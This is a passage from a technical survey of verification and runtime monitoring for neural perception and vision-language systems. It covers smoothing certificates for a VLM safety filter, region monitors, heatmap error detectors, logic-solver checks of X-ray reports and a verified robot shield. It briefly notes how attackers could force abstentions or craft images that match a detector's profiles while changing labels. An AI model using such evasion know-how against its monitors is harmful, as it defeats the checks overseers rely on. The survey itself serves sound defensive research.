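p ≥ (q − e)/(1 − e)

The two formulas compare as follows when both ε and e are 0.1:

| Lower limit for q | Correction with equal errors | Cautious lower limit for p |
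|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0.506 | 0.450 |
| 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.556 |
| 0.993 | 1.116 | 0.992 |

A probability cannot be 1.116, so 1,000 unanimous verdicts are incompatible with a sorter that mislabels a tenth of all answers in both directions. The cautious formula lowers the radius for these verdicts only from 1.23 to 1.21, so a 10% error rate matters little when nearly all answers look harmless. It matters much more when the vote is close.

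### Changing the text as well

Seferis and colleagues keep the text fixed, but a user can change both the text and the image. Separate certificates for the image and the text, each holding the other input fixed, don't cover changes to both at once. Delattre, Wu and colleagues derive a joint certificate in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026). They add Gaussian noise to the image, randomly replace some of the appended tokens (pieces of words), and compute the worst combined change.

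They tested it on LLaVA-Guard, a model that flags unsafe combinations of image and text, using pairs in which neither the image nor the text was unsafe on its own. On 100 pairs, the average image radius was 3.99 for smoothing the image alone and 3.76 when the certificate also allowed one added token. With σ = 0.5, the joint certificate covered 38% of pairs for an image change of up to 0.5 together with three added tokens, and almost none for five or more added tokens. Computing the joint certificate took about 500 seconds per pair with 10,000 samples, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone.

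These radii are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the smoothed model uses a much lower threshold than a majority vote. It flags a pair if the probability of an unsafe verdict on a noisy copy is above 0.0046%, or about one in 22,000. If half the copies look unsafe and σ = 1, a majority vote gives a radius of 0, but this rule gives 3.9. The low threshold makes a flag very hard to remove but also causes more false alarms on harmless pairs.

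### Which model the certificate covers

The theorem guarantees the majority answer over noisy copies of the image, but the unsmoothed vision-language model answers the image it receives, without noise or a vote. The theorem therefore doesn't support Seferis and colleagues' claim that the computed radius is a sound lower bound on the robustness radius of the unsmoothed model, which they call "the original VLM".

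Suppose a model refuses a request for every image except those in a tiny ball around one picture, 0.1 away from the original image. Random noise would practically never land in that ball, so the model would refuse for all 1,000 noisy copies and the certified radius would be 1.23. The smoothed model does refuse throughout that radius, but the original model fails at a distance of 0.1. Adversarial attacks look for such rare failures. Cohen and colleagues say explicitly that the original classifier may lack the smoothed classifier's stability.

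The certificate only helps if the operator runs the vote every time someone uses the model. Even when the vote comes out harmless, the certificate doesn't cover the original model's answer to the unaltered image, if that is what the system releases. Releasing the answer to one random noisy copy isn't safe either. For 1,000 unanimous copies, the theorem guarantees that at least 89% of such answers are harmless at half the certified radius, but it guarantees only about half at the edge. The system could instead release an answer that the sorter has labelled harmless, and the remaining risk would be that the sorter mislabelled it.

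The vote taken when the system is in use is also a sample, so it needs its own limit on the chance of error. Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstains when the leading class is not clearly ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise this rate by choosing an image near the edge of the ball, where the vote is almost tied. A system that guards against harmful requests can treat an abstention as a refusal, but a car's braking system has no such default.

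## Keeping a guarantee valid when the model is used

A proof over a box of embeddings covers only photographs whose embeddings fall inside the box, and nobody can show in advance that every future truck photograph will. The classifier already computes an embedding for each image, so a program can check whether it lies inside the box while the classifier is in use. The proof applies to the images that pass this check, and the operator needs another way to handle the rest.

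### A monitor for the region

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) proposed such a monitor for a network developed by Audi. The network takes a camera image and computes the next point the car should drive to and the car's orientation there. Among other properties, they checked that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right.

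The condition "the road bends to the right" is as hard to express in pixels as "has wheels". Cheng and colleagues worked before CLIP existed, so they trained a small classifier to recognise the condition. The classifier takes the output of a late layer of the Audi network as its input, and people labelled its training data. The check then has three steps.

1. Record the smallest and largest value that each neuron in the late layer takes on the training images.
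2. Ask a solver whether any point within these limits makes the small classifier answer "bends right" while the rest of the network steers far left. If no such point exists, the property holds throughout the region.
3. In use, compare each new image's neuron values with the limits and raise a warning if any value is outside.

Cheng and colleagues could instead have computed limits that provably contain the values from every possible image. But those limits also allow images without texture, and the solver then returns counterexamples that experts reject as unrealistic.

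Even the limits from training images were often too loose, so in some cases Cheng and colleagues also recorded the smallest and largest difference between the values of neighbouring neurons. These extra limits exclude some corners of the box that contain no training data, and they are still linear, so a solver can handle them.

Using limits from the training data, they proved the far-left property. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight when the road bends right, and they suspect the network itself is the main reason.

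The small classifier failed for some conditions. For example, it did little better than chance at recognising vehicles in adjacent lanes. Cheng and colleagues explain that late layers tend to discard information the output doesn't need. Using a late layer therefore makes the solver's task easier but limits the conditions that can be used in a property.

### Which part is proved

The solver proves that, for every point in the region, the network does not steer far left if the small classifier outputs "bends right". The monitor's test is also exact, so this holds for every image that passes.

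The proof doesn't cover an image of a right-hand bend if the small classifier misses the bend, and how often that happens is a statistical question. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the classifier misses it. They conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network behaves safely on any training images the classifier misses.

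This figure can be misleadingly high because γ is a share of all images. Suppose 5% of images show a right-hand bend and the classifier misses one in ten of them. Then γ is 0.5% and the guarantee is 99.5%, but the proof leaves out 10% of the right-hand bends. The opposite error, answering "bends right" on a straight road, is harmless here because it only makes the proof cover more images than necessary.

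One can also check the running property directly at a single image, which takes little time compared with encoding the image. This catches every violation, inside the region or outside it. The proof shows before deployment that the direct check can never fail inside the region, so the designer needs no fallback there.

How much this helps depends on how many images stay inside the region. By the earlier calculation, a box drawn from the extremes of 2,100 truck images could exclude up to 49% of new ones. Cheng and colleagues point out that a warning is informative even without a proof, because it may reveal a gap in the training data or conditions the system was not designed for.

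### When the environment changes

An error rate measured on one road may not hold on another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, calculate how far an earlier analysis still applies. One of their test systems is a simulated car that estimates its position from images and must gain momentum to climb a hill.

For each combination of position and speed, they count how often the estimate is off by a given amount and turn the counts into intervals with the Clopper-Pearson method. A program called a model checker then finds the lowest probability of a safe run that is compatible with these intervals. For a new environment, they collect new runs and compute the probability that its error rates still lie within the old intervals. The resulting guarantee is nested. With invented numbers, there might be a 90% probability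 that the old analysis still applies, and if it does, at least 99% of runs are safe.

Peper and colleagues compute the first probability separately for each state of the car and recommend using the median as the overall figure. The lowest value would be more cautious, but it is too sensitive to states with little data. With a median of 90%, the old intervals could still be wrong in almost half the states, so the median can't support a guarantee for the whole system.

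### Comparing an image with profiles of past behaviour

A region monitor doesn't detect wrong labels, such as when ResNet18 labels the plane as a ship. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) try to catch such mistakes with strength comparisons. All six co-wrote the 2024 work with Mangal, and both studies use the same ResNet18, CLIP model and type of alignment map.

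Their method compares each of the 18 RIVAL10 attributes with every other in a 324-cell grid called a semantic heatmap. A cell is 1 if the row's attribute scores higher than the column's. For each label, they build one profile from images correctly given that label and another from images incorrectly given it. A cell in a profile is 1 if the comparison holds for at least 60% of the images in that group. The method flags a new image if its heatmap overlaps more with the incorrect group's profile than with the correct group's.

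The overlap is the number of cells that are 1 in both grids divided by the number that are 1 in at least one. If there are no ties, every image has 153 ones, one for each pair of concepts. Suppose the correct profile has 120 ones and shares 110 with the image, while the incorrect profile has 100 and shares 85. The overlaps are 110/163 = 0.67 and 85/168 = 0.51, so the image passes.

Hu and colleagues put the detection accuracy at about 80%, both for ordinary misclassifications and for adversarial images. Their overall figures are more varied. PGD is projected gradient descent, and FAB and FGSM are two other standard attacks. The limit is either on the change to each colour value or on the total distance:

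| Images to detect | Share detected | Share of other images that passed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit per colour value | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB, limit per colour value | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM, limit per colour value | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| PGD, limit on total distance | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary misclassifications | 16.3% | 95.1% |

For the first three attacks, the two rates average about 80%. The low rate for the fourth attack matters little, since ResNet18 still labelled 96.3% of those images correctly.

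The last row conflicts with the separate results for the ten classes, whose detection rates range from 50% to 100% and so can't combine to 16.3%. The test used only about 40 misclassified images, or four per class, and about 1,200 correctly classified ones. If the totals are right, the method flagged about 7 misclassified images and 60 correctly classified ones. If the class rates are right, it flagged about 30 and 340. In both cases, about nine out of ten flagged images were correctly classified.

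### Errors in the encoder and in the head

Hu and colleagues also used the alignment map to locate errors. They mapped the ResNet18 embedding of a misclassified image into CLIP's space and let CLIP's head label it. They attribute the error to ResNet18's encoder if this label differs from the one CLIP gives the image itself, and to ResNet18's head if the two labels agree.

ResNet18 mislabelled 163 test images, of which CLIP labelled 145 correctly. The method attributed 61 of these 145 errors (42%) to the encoder and 84 (58%) to the head. Under the PGD attack with a limit per colour value, ResNet18 mislabelled every image, and the method attributed 93% of the errors to the encoder. Proofs over embeddings don't cover the encoder, so they would miss the source of nearly all these adversarial errors.

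The 42% is less certain. To test the method, Hu and colleagues damaged ResNet18 by randomising some of its weights. The method correctly attributed 91% of the errors when the damage was spread through the encoder and 98% when it was in the head. But when they damaged a single block inside the encoder, the method wrongly attributed 72% of the errors to the head. A poor fit of the alignment map could produce the opposite mistake, attributing the head's errors to the encoder.

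The split also helps explain why the heatmaps can detect errors but can't prove that a classification is correct. A heatmap describes the encoder's output, so it may look normal when the head makes the mistake. For trucks misclassified because of the head, only two of the 72 relevant comparisons had a satisfaction rate that differed by more than 0.2 from the rate for correctly classified trucks. An image that matches the correct profile resembles images that were classified correctly, but it may still be misclassified. The detection rates also apply only to similar images and to attacks aimed at the classifier alone. An attacker who knows the profiles could search for an image that changes the label and still matches the correct profile.

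### Checking each answer with a logic solver

A formal check can also work on a single output, without a region of images or embeddings. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applies such a check to chest X-ray reports written by vision-language models. The findings section of each report describes what is visible, and the impression section states the diagnoses. The system checks whether the diagnoses follow from the findings.

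A language model first translates the findings into yes-or-no statements from a fixed list, and counts anything the report doesn't mention as absent. A second set of statements contains medical rules, which another language model drafted and clinicians corrected. For example, a blunted costophrenic angle, the normally sharp corner between the ribs and the diaphragm, implies pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. To check that diagnosis, the logic solver Z3 looks for a way to satisfy

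findings ∧ rules ∧ ¬(pleural effusion)

If there is none, the diagnosis follows; otherwise, the system marks it as unsupported. The same test also finds diagnoses that follow from the findings but are missing from the impression.

The solver's answer is a proof about one report, and it doesn't cover the next report or a slightly different X-ray. It also doesn't check whether the findings match the image, so if the model invents a blunted angle, a diagnosis based on it passes. Singh and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on correct findings, a faithful translation and correct rules. They checked 100 translations by hand and found no errors. If these were a random sample, the error rate is at most 3% with 95% confidence.

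On two datasets with known diagnoses, removing unsupported diagnoses from the reports raised precision, the share of stated diagnoses that are correct, by 0.2 to 18 percentage points for all seven models tested. Recall, the share of actual diagnoses that the report states, fell by 1 to 9 points. Singh and colleagues also report that 93% to 98% of the remaining diagnoses were "sound". By their definition this should be 100%, since the filter keeps only diagnoses that the findings support, so the reported figure must measure something else.

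### Confining the check to a small module

The proofs over embeddings were hard to apply because nobody knows which embeddings realistic images produce. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) avoids this problem with a robot design called FEARL. A large controller processes the camera image and the instruction, then sends a short list of numbers, the context vector, to a small safety module. The module also receives readings from simple sensors, and it alone chooses the action.

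For any input, the last step of the controller squeezes each number in the context vector into the range from −1 to 1. The region is a box with these limits, so it contains every vector that can occur. This is the favourable containment case and needs no monitor. The safety module has two layers of 32 units each, which is small enough to analyse.

A safety rule names a range R of sensor readings and the actions that are forbidden there. With k for the length of the context vector, the module must satisfy

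∀s ∈ R, ∀z ∈ [−1, 1]ᵏ: module(s, z) is not a forbidden action

In the indoor experiments, a LiDAR (a laser distance sensor) measures 11 distances of up to 3 metres, spread over the half-circle in front of the robot. One rule forbids driving forward when the three middle distances are all 0.2 metres or less. In the outdoor experiments, the sensor inputs are the robot's position and heading, and the rules forbid driving towards a nearby boundary.

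The module doesn't satisfy its rules for every input, so the designers divide the possible inputs into boxes before deployment and certify as many boxes as they can. When an input falls in an uncertified box, a program called a shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) tested this combination on smaller networks. Five of its navigation networks had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a solver found unsafe inputs for all five. Running a shield at every step slowed the networks by a factor of 31 to 40, although the shield replaced only 5% to 11% of the actions. The combined method saves time by leaving the shield off when the input is inside a box certified as safe.

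### The form of the guarantee

FEARL certifies boxes with an extended version of ε-ProVe, which Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. The method draws n random points from a box. It certifies the box if all the points are safe and marks it unsafe if all are unsafe. If the results are mixed, it halves the box and repeats the test on each half, down to a size limit.

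This is a sampled test, so a certified box may contain violations. Corsi and colleagues aim for a 99.99% probability that violations make up at most 0.5% of the certified volume, using 3,500 points per box. If more than 0.5% of a box violates a rule, the chance that all the points miss the violations is less than

0.995³⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁸

The 99.99% figure then holds for up to about 4,200 certified boxes under the published formula. The size limit of 20 halvings allows about a million boxes, and the formula gives 97.5% for that many.

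The requirement "for every context vector" thus becomes a claim about volume. It leads to a limit on how often the shielded robot breaks a rule:

violation rate ≤ ρ · D · V

Here ρ is the permitted share of violations, V is the certified share of the volume, and D is the highest density of the robot's actual inputs relative to an even spread. For ρ = 0.005, V = 0.8 and D = 10, the limit is 4%. But D may be very large. In one indoor version, three of the context numbers encode which of three targets the robot should reach. If they take only three combinations of values, the actual inputs fill no volume, so D is infinite and there is no limit.

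Random points also rarely land near the corners of a box with many dimensions, but a controller can push many context numbers close to −1 or 1 at once. A solver would remove this uncertainty. In the 2024 work, Corsi and colleagues judged that ε-ProVe's result did not guarantee absolute correctness, so they rechecked every certified box with the solver Marabou. FEARL's module is far smaller than many networks that solvers handle, so the same check seems feasible there.

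### Certified volumes and interventions

Corsi and colleagues tested FEARL in three simulated settings, with two controllers in the indoor one. SmolVLA is an existing vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into robot actions.

| Setting | Sensor inputs | Context numbers | Certified volume | Actions replaced | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
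| Playground (2D) | 2 | 64 | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 11 | 12 | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 11 | 16 | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 3 | 128 | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

Certification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. Violation rates ranged from 0 to 2.7% without the shield and were zero in every setting with it.

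The loss of performance was small, as Corsi and colleagues say, except for SmolVLA, whose success rate fell by 12 points. An indoor episode can last 500 steps, so replacing 1.13% of the actions can mean five or six interventions per episode. SmolVLA needed about nine times as many interventions as the custom controller, even though its certified volume was larger. Certified volume is a poor guide to how often the shield acts, because that depends on which inputs the robot encounters.

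The denominator of the percentages is also unclear. The indoor rules apply only when two or three neighbouring distances are all at most 0.2 metres, which is less than 1% of the sensor range. No rule can fail elsewhere, so the 78.9% is probably a share of only the part where the rules apply.

Corsi and colleagues then ran a related version on a physical robot for 18 episodes. The robot had no collisions with the shield and a collision rate of 27.8% without it, which matches 5 of 18 episodes. If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall in the unshielded episodes only about 2% of the time. Still, 18 episodes without a collision show only that the collision rate is at most 15%, with 95% confidence. For this version, they certified 77.1% of the volume using 100 points per box and stated a confidence of 97.6% for the same limit of 0.5%. The published formula gives 39% for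 a single box with these settings, so the 97.6% must come from a different calculation.

### Properties that FEARL cannot express

A FEARL rule has to hold for every context vector, so its condition can mention only what the sensors measure, not what the controller recognises. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a rule that a robot should not put a glass cup near the edge of a table. A distance sensor can't identify a glass cup, and only the controller, which the check leaves out, has that information. FEARL can't check the running property either, because both the label truck and the concept scores depend on what the picture shows. Corsi and colleagues leave richer rules about sequences of actions, or about several robots, to future work.

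Even a rule about distances covers only what the sensor registers. A chair leg that reflects only one of the 11 rays triggers none of the indoor rules. On the physical robot, a ray without a valid reading counts as 3 metres of free space, so a pane of glass that reflects the laser away from the sensor would look like open floor. The module could then drive forward without breaking any rule.
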